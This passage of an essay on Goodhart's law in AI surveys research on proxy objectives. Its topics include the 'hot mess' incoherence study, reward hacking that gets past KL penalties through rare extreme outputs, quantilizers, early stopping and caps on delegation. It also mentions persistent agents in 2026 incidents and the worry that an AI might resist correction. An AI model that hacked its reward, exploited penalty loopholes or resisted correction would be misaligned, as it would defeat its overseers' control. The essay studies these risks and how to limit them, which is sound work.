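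She also thinks buyers would prefer such systems if maximizers cause trouble, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. But she thinks buyers would probably still choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. The electricity company, for example, might be happy with a system that neglected customers who had no other supplier.

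Thorstad also points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, even if power is useful for most goals, an agent with several goals won't necessarily seize it when doing so would conflict with some of them.

The budget model partly supports Thorstad, since giving y even a hundredth of the weight of x prevented most of the damage. But a minor scruple helps only if it concerns the thing that would otherwise be harmed. Thorstad is also arguing against a much larger claim, that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. An AI that would never do that might still cause lesser harm.

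### Systematic or erratic failure

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that intelligence makes agents more single-minded. He notes that the usual fear of superintelligent AI assumes it would be "supercoherent", while people, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are "a hot mess" of irrational and self-undermining behavior. He tested the idea with a survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well their behavior fits a single consistent set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey relied on the impressions of 15 people, and the results may reflect how hard it is to guess what a complicated agent wants.

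Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model fails the same way every time, to 1, when its failures have no common direction.

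For programming tasks they scored each run by the tests that the code passed. If a model fails a given test in a share f of its runs, the bias term is f² and the variance is f(1 − f), so the incoherence for that test is 1 − f:

| Runs that fail the test | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, worked on 500 real software problems, and said how they would act in situations such as being disconnected. Each model tried each task at least 30 times.

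The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that a model's errors became more incoherent the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. This held even among runs on the same question. When they split those runs at the median length, the errors in the longer half were more incoherent, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on the easy questions and slightly more erratic on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but larger Llama 3 models weren't more erratic on the hardest questions.

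In a separate experiment, small networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the system wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

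The blog post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects that the measure does not reflect how large or how dangerous the errors are. A very capable model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter adds that many games reward unpredictable play, so an expert player who mixed strategies would look incoherent too.

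In a reply to the post, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, which was whether errors agree from one run to the next. They had not studied whether a model's errors agree within a run, which matters a great deal for an agent with a flawed proxy. According to the table, a model that cheats on a test in one run out of ten has errors that are 90% incoherent, even if its cheating is always skillful and persistent.

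Another commenter called the finding about length trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. This seems wrong for the programming tasks, because failing every test more often would have lowered the measured incoherence, but it rose.

A more serious limit is that the study had no flawed proxy. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective and the gap between the training objective and what people want. They chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the second gap was negligible. With a badly specified objective, they worry that this gap would come to dominate, because the other errors shrink as models improve. Some invented numbers show how:

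| Model | Flaw in the objective | Failure to learn it | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Strong | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.51 | 20% |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The total error is the square of the sum of the first two numbers, plus the variance. Most of the weak model's failures are erratic, while all of the perfect model's failures come from the objective.

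Correcting erratic errors has the same effect. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias did not change. A company that has several copies of a system check one another's work would probably get fewer accidents but just as much of whatever the proxy rewards.

So the study is some evidence against the fear that capable models will steadily pursue goals of their own. But it suggests more reason for concern about an AI that pursues a faulty objective its developers gave it, and the summary recommends worrying relatively more about reward hacking.

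### Why agents may come to search harder

Several commenters on the critical post argue that whatever today's models do, AI companies are working hard to build agents that stay on course through long tasks, and measure progress by how long a task an agent can finish. One of the study's authors replied that companies reduce total error and don't care how it divides into bias and variance. That is a fair answer about the measure, but it also implies that models will get better at hitting the targets they were trained on, which is what search strength means for a system with a flawed target.

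Difficult goals also require search. An agent can tidy a house by following fixed rules because people already know how to do it, but nobody can write rules for curing a disease that has no cure. An agent that finds a cure must have tried methods its designers didn't think of. Grace's weak pseudo-agents may be safe partly because they can't search for such methods. If customers will pay most for what people can't do themselves, competition will favor agents that search for unforeseen methods, and some of those methods will exploit the proxy.

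The strength of this pull may depend on where new systems come from. The post *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that an AI that rapidly rewrote itself would probably become a maximizer, because it would keep removing its own inconsistencies. If many moderately agentic systems in an economy built their successors more slowly, buyers' demands for trust and reliability might limit how agentic those successors became.

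Some agents are already persistent, as Claude Opus 4.7 was in the 2026 incidents. Persistence isn't maximization, since a persistent agent may stop at the first option that works. But an agent can do harm without looking for the best option, if it searches far enough to find a harmful one and has no sufficient reason to reject it.

A system's builders therefore partly choose how hard it searches, and the objection is right that this choice isn't settled in advance. A company that knew its system was a weak pseudo-agent could give it new controls with less worry. But this is hard to know, because a planner and a bundle of reflexes may behave identically until they are given a new control.

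### The same argument applied to people

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith applies the reasoning about AI to humans. According to extremal Goodhart, two sets of values can agree about every familiar case and still favor completely different worlds once an agent can bring about almost anything. This reasoning isn't specific to machines and doesn't require a minimum difference in values, so it could apply to people too, since their values certainly differ.

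Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, would both pay for a hospital. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. People also disagree about Yudkowsky's own examples of ruined futures. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated perfect experiences or with a pleasant life inside a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile.

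A book, a love affair or a bad meal may slightly change someone's values, and by the same reasoning they then can't trust their own future self with unlimited power any more than they can trust other people. Carlsmith calls this distrust of everyone but oneself a deeper "atheism".

He doesn't hold this view, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted paperclips. But he thinks the standard arguments lead towards it, and that people who accept them have to say where they stop applying. One could reject the arguments because any argument that reaches such a conclusion about one's neighbors must contain a mistake. Or one could accept the conclusion and say that nobody should have that much power.

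History can't settle the matter, because no person has ever had such options. Even the Chinese emperors in Mann's account couldn't reach most of their subjects. Carlsmith observes that people with different values live together partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what their neighbors would do as dictators. On this view, much of the danger comes from unchecked power, whoever holds it.

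A comment under the essay argues that if adding powerful agents with different values always made a person worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The commenter doubts that he would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though his share of the power would be ten times as large. This seems right, and it fits the budget model. The worry concerns agents who can lower other people's floors, and most newcomers can't do that, though they can produce things and trade them.

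### Shared values, contentment and boundaries

People's values may be similar enough that anyone would use great power tolerably well, while an AI's values may be too different. People share bodies, genes and upbringings, and their values might converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, who predicts that the first artificial minds will be tangles of conflicting drives, and that what they end up wanting will depend on the details of how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes people rather well. Similar origins must make human values closer to one another than to a randomly chosen goal, but we don't know how close they need to be, and Grace raised the same unanswered question about AI. An AI that learned from human writing would presumably have somewhat similar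 values too.

Another answer is that human wants saturate. A ruler who has enough palaces may turn to other people's welfare. Suppose a ruler divides a budget between himself and everyone else, and that he cares about others a little but always less than about his own next unit. The table gives what is left for others if his own wants stop at 10 units and if they never stop:

| Budget | Left for others if his wants stop at 10 | Left for others if his wants never stop |
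|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0 |

More resources for the contented ruler make everyone else better off, provided he cares about them at least slightly. Otherwise he might leave the 990 units unused. The result also depends on which of his wants saturate. A ruler with enough palaces can go on wanting more guards for them, because no number of guards makes him perfectly safe. Carlsmith also remarks that if saturation solves the problem for people, developers might build AI systems whose values saturate too. Saturation is therefore a reason for hope about both people and AI systems, and doesn't show that they differ.

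People also treat some things as not theirs to take. Someone who respects a neighbor's property doesn't weigh the neighbor's garden against her own plans. In the budget model, this restraint acts like a floor that the agent sets for itself, and it would work as well as an external one for as long as the agent kept to it. It would also protect things that the agent's goals leave out, which may explain why people with very different ideas of a good life can live as neighbors.

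But people respect boundaries partly because laws, reputations and the neighbor's ability to object deter trespassing. Grace notes that even unusually evil people mostly avoid doing anything too terrible, because it isn't in their interest, and she expects incentives to restrain more capable agents less well. A ruler who can rewrite property law no longer faces most of those deterrents.

### Whether power changes people

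Psychologists have studied whether power changes how people behave or only reveals what they were already like. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. They measured *moral identity*, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behavior in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behavior in people with a strong one.

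The same feeling thus led to opposite behavior in different people, which suggests that power mostly brings out traits people already have. But feeling powerful also changed how alert people were to the moral side of a situation, making those with a strong moral identity more alert and those with a weak one less alert. An AI with a fixed proxy and fixed judgment would not change in this way, although the decline in Claude Mythos 5's judgment during its long run in the 2026 incidents was a fairly similar change.

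Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave leaders real money to divide between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose a payout that raised their own earnings but lowered the group's total. The experimenters varied leaders' power by changing how many followers they had and how much choice they had over the payouts. In the first study, with 478 participants, more followers and more choice each led to more corrupt decisions.

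The second of these changes is the most relevant to the question of fixed objectives, because it gives the leader more options. A person who always wanted a certain mixture of money and a clear conscience might take a modest sum when he has few options and a corrupt one when he has more. He would look corrupted even though his values hadn't changed. Having more followers may have a similar effect if it means there are more people to take from. The result is therefore what one would expect whether or not power corrupts.

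A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time and gives better evidence of change. Leaders who scored as more honest made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the later effect of power. If a leader's choices get worse while his options stay the same, he has either changed or learned something, such as that nobody punishes him. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both more power and more testosterone at the outset, so the effect of power also depended on the leader.

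Neither experiment gave anyone much power compared with a government's, and most of the stakes were small. The experiments suggest that people's character and their options both affect how they behave, and that a study has to hold one constant to measure the effect of the other. Character is easier to hold constant in an AI system, because a company can freeze its weights.

### Old tastes and new sweeteners

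Human tastes in food are a much larger case of old preferences applied to new options. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and gave their descendants a liking for sweetness. That liking served them well when the sweetest foods available were ripe fruit and honey. Later, people learned to make ice cream, and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection had favored would hardly have predicted that people would make a sweet substance because it provides so little energy.

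Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to argue that developers can't foresee what an AI will want from what they trained it to do. The example also fits the pattern of the outage system well. Sweetness was a proxy for nourishment, and factories widened the range of foods people could choose from. But natural selection has no intentions, so the term "intended objective" applies only loosely.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope had answered an earlier version of the ice cream example. He argues that people learn to want ice cream by eating some and finding it rewarding, rather than inheriting a desire for it from their ancestors. Their ancestors never had that experience, so on his view modern people developed different wants because they had different training. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for doing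 bad things.

Pope seems right that people learn to want ice cream. But they learn it from an inborn reward for sweetness, which is roughly as old as Yudkowsky and Soares say, and new foods exposed that reward's flaw. The example then looks more like the reinforcement learning experiments, in which the reward stayed the same and the agent's habits changed, than like an agent with fixed goals. An AI with frozen weights can't acquire a new taste in this way, but one that keeps learning after it gets more options could.

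A more practical objection is that developers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead, test a system on options it doesn't yet have, and change its training within weeks if it picks a bad one, as humans with evolved tastes pick ice cream. How much this helps depends on whether developers can recognize the bad option in time.

The human outcome was also fairly mild. Sweet food has damaged many people's health, but they haven't given up everything else for it. Their other wants compete with the taste for sugar, and they can see the harm and respond to it, sometimes by choosing sucralose. In the budget model, an AI that maximizes x has no other wants, so it would keep pursuing x.

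## How much power to give an agent with an imperfect objective

An agent that would pursue x without end can still be useful if something stops it in time. The electricity company could limit its outage system's search so that the system doesn't look for the highest score. Or it could limit the system's options so that even the highest-scoring one isn't harmful. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some amount of pressure on a suitable proxy does good, but a company also needs a way to find that amount.

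### Choosing at random from the best of a trusted set

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a set of trusted actions and their probabilities, such as what a company's engineers do and how often. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the engineers. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer, though only over actions an engineer might take.

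Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm therefore grows by at most the same factor, whatever is wrong with the proxy. Suppose an engineer's action has a one-in-a-million chance of blacking out the city. With q = 0.01, the system's chance is at most one in ten thousand, even if every action that causes a blackout scores near the top. A maximizer would be certain to cause a blackout if the highest-scoring action caused one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps harm within this limit.

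The earlier example with 1,000 grid policies shows the effect. If the trusted set contains all of them with equal probability, the results are:

| Fraction q | Average true value | Chance of disabled thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% |

Reweighting the same policies by their scores reached an average of only about 0.74, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of disabling the thresholds. The quantilizer does better because an action gets no extra probability for scoring far above the others in the top fraction. But the result still depends heavily on q, and the company can't tell from the method that 0.1 is safe and 0.001 is not.

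The guarantee also holds when a quantilizer is given more power. If it gains control of the reporting threshold, it will raise the threshold to a hundred years at most 1/q times as often as engineers would, and they would almost never do so. Giving new options to a quantilizer is much less dangerous than giving them to a maximizer, as long as the trusted set stays the same.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose a blackout happens only when six switches are all in their dangerous positions, and engineers put each switch in its dangerous position one time in ten. They would cause a blackout by chance once in a million tries. A system that quantilizes each switch separately with q = 0.1 could choose the dangerous position every time, and cause a blackout on every try. Quantilizing the whole sequence would keep the chance to at most one in 100,000, but the system would have to choose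 among complete sequences that engineers might produce, which leaves it less room to do better than the engineers.

The trusted set can also contain more harm than its average shows. Suppose 99% of the engineers' actions each have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other 1% each have an unmeasured harm of 99, so the average is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses only those actions, and each one it takes does an unmeasured harm of 99.

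Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple games, using recordings of human players as the trusted set. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so a maximizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than proxy maximizers in all three games. Compared with imitating the human players and ignoring the proxy, they did clearly better only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two games.

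### Penalties for straying from a baseline

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They start with a baseline model whose behavior they consider acceptable, then train it to maximize

proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the baseline,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the model stays close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. The model can give the baseline's answers nearly all the time and, very rarely, an answer with an enormous undeserved score. Suppose the chance that a baseline answer scores above x is 1/x³. The table shows three ways to raise the average score by about 15:

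| Rare answers score above | Share of rare answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

The penalty for the same gain shrinks as the rare answers become more extreme. The higher score barely benefits people, because nearly all the answers are the ones they would have received anyway. By contrast, if the baseline's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

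This proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They worry more about holding the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do. The model can then make its hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or by letting its ordinary answers get worse. Once the hacks get enough reward, it loses less reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse than by hacking less often.

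The reward models they tested didn't offer this opportunity. Using the highest-scoring string they could find for 1% of outputs would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but that creates a new error where real value is heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

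*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty based on how much the new policy and the baseline differ in how often they reach each situation and take each action there. The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies would choose in each situation, so it can be small even when their results are very different. In the paper's insulin simulation, where the proxy rewards saving money, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the baseline each time and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

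They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalizes rare events much more heavily. If the new policy makes an outcome a thousand times as likely, that outcome counts for about 7 in the KL average but about 1,000 in the χ² average. In the three rows of the table above, the χ² divergence would be roughly 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so more extreme hacks would be penalized more instead of less.

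Their theorem gives a minimum for the gain in the intended objective V. Let r be the correlation between V and the proxy U in the baseline's behavior, and measure gains in standard deviations of that behavior. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

If the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2, V must rise by at least 1 when χ² is 4. When χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so V may have fallen by as much as 0.5. A better proxy requires less of a penalty, because the factor √(1 − r²) shrinks from 0.6 at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.14 at 0.99.

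Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with each kind of penalty and scored them on the intended objective, where higher is better:

| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

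A fifth experiment used a language model, for which the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. The χ² penalty gave 16.94, the KL penalty 16.81 and the baseline 16.37.

These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each comes from the penalty strength that scored best on the intended objective, which a company usually can't measure directly. Staying near a good baseline also limits how well an agent can do. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained directly on the intended objective scored −2.65, far above any agent that stayed near the baseline.

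A promotion makes this harder because the baseline contains no examples of how to use a control that the system has never had. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a policy that uses the new control. The company can forbid the control, which makes the promotion pointless, or collect examples of people using it well.

### Stopping before the turn

Training usually raises the proxy score gradually, so developers could also stop it at the right moment. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain when to stop.

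They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a direction in which policies get better. If the proxy reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the intended reward's, moving along it improves both at first. Once the policy reaches a side of the shape, training can raise the proxy only by moving along that side, which may lower the intended reward.

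A two-dimensional example shows this. Let V = x + y and U = x, whose gradients are 45 degrees apart. Suppose training starts at (3, 3) and no policy can have 2x + y above 11. Training first raises x to 4, which raises V from 6 to 7. After that, each further unit of x reduces y by two units, so training ends at (5.5, 0), where V is 5.5.

For a proxy scaled like this one, the rule is to stop training when the amount the proxy rises per unit of distance falls below sin θ, where θ is the largest angle developers think possible between the proxy and the intended objective. In the example, θ is 45 degrees, so the cutoff is 0.71. The proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance before the path hits the side and by 0.45 afterwards, so training stops at (4, 3), where V peaks.

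The rule is designed for the worst case. If people had wanted x − y instead, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, sliding along the side would have helped them, but the rule would still have stopped the optimization. When Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on many small simulated worlds, it prevented every decline in the intended reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Without the rule, the intended reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of their experiments. They recommend stopping early mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

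The developers also have to know θ. If they think θ is at most 20 degrees in the example, the cutoff is 0.34 and training continues to the worst point on the path. They might estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of behavior. But θ depends on which policies are possible, so an estimate made before a promotion may be wrong afterward.

### A cap on what the agent may do

Economists have studied the other approach, limiting the agent's options, since the 1970s. In Bengt Holmström's model of delegation, a principal lets a better-informed agent decide but chooses which decisions to permit. The principal can't pay the agent to decide differently.

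*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates the standard case. The best decision for the principal is θ (here a number, not an angle), which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the agent knows θ, and the agent wants θ + b, where b is a constant bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what that side wants.

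Suppose the outage system decides how many crews to send to new faults. The right number is between 0 and 100, depending on damage that only the system can see, but the system's objective always favors sending 30 more. Measured in hundreds of crews, b is 0.3. If the company lets the system decide freely, it always sends 30 too many, and the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. If the company ignores the system and always sends 50, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is slightly better than giving the system full discretion.

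A cap does better than either. Under a cap c, the system sends θ + b when it can and c otherwise, so the cap matters only when θ is above c − b. The best cap equals the average value of θ in those cases, which is halfway between c − b and 1. Solving c = (c − b + 1)/2 gives

c = 1 − b.

With a cap of 70 crews, the average loss falls to 0.054. The general formula for b up to 0.5 is b² − (4/3)b³:

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion | Loss with the best cap |
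|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The agent's discretion shrinks as its bias grows and disappears at b = 0.5, where the agent always chooses the cap. For smaller biases, some discretion is better than none because the agent's information helps more than its bias hurts.

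The company probably won't know the bias exactly. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that a single cap for every possible agent is still best if the principal's utility curves sharply enough. In the crew example, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of b². If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, that cap is about 0.64, compared with 0.7 when b is known to be 0.3. Uncertainty about the bias is therefore a reason to grant less discretion, even when the average bias is the same.

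A simple cap isn't always the best rule. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that permitting a single unbroken range of decisions is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) notes that earlier work found it best to permit just two decisions when the agent's bias changes sharply with the circumstances.

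A constant bias is also much milder than the kind of error that extremal Goodhart describes. An agent that aims to send 30 crews too many will never send 1,000, even if it can, so removing the cap can't raise the average loss above 0.09. But an agent whose proxy rewards sending more crews will always send as many as it can, and its loss is 0.083 with a cap of 0.5, 0.33 with a cap of 1 and about 90 with a cap of 10. This agent never uses its information about the damage, so that information is worthless to the company, and in the model, the company does best to give the agent no discretion.

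The cap also limits only how many crews the system sends to new faults. The system might still send the fastest 70 there and leave the slowest for everyone else. The company needs to know roughly how large the bias is, which way it points and where else it could show up. For an agent with a strange learned objective, that may be as hard to know as the objective itself.

### A general limit on optimization

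Maier and colleagues argue in "Take Goodhart Seriously" that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimization as a matter of principle, because nobody can find in advance the point beyond which more optimization does harm. A capable agent might resist correction after that point. Training it not to resist wouldn't reliably help, because the instruction not to resist would be another imperfect objective, and the agent might learn it imperfectly.

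Their proposal is to stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or to keep the network too small to optimize further, but they give no figure for either. This is a weakness because developers who don't know where the breaking point is can't tell how far below it they are. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming a limit on how wrong the proxy is. A single figure would also suit few systems. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimization, so a limit strict enough for a poor proxy would leave much of a good one unused.

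Limiting a system's training also does not remove any of the actions available to it. A moderately trained system could still do great harm if the company gave it control of the reporting threshold and it had learned to use that control.

Limiting an agent's power also gives up some of its benefits. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers are less likely to find extraordinary strategies, whether good or bad. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose a limit gives up 25 of the 100 units of benefit that a system would produce each year, and prevents a 1% yearly chance of disaster. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the limit prevents an average loss of only 10 units a year and isn't worthwhile, but at 10,000 units it prevents an average loss of 100 a year, which is more than the 25 it gives up.

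Competing developers may drop the limit even when keeping it would be better overall. Suppose a developer that drops it gains 10 units from new customers and causes 30 units of expected harm, only 3 of which fall on that developer. Each developer does better by dropping the limit, whatever the others do, and together they cause three times as much harm as they gain. Maier and colleagues observe that leading laboratories are pursuing more autonomous systems for their economic, scientific and military potential. A general limit on training would therefore probably need a law or an agreement, and a way to check that developers comply.

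Limits on options are easier to impose in one respect, because whoever grants the authority can also withhold it. The electricity company can let only people set the reporting threshold, no matter who developed its system or how hard they trained it. But it can't withhold options that the system acquires without permission, such as access to another company's computers.
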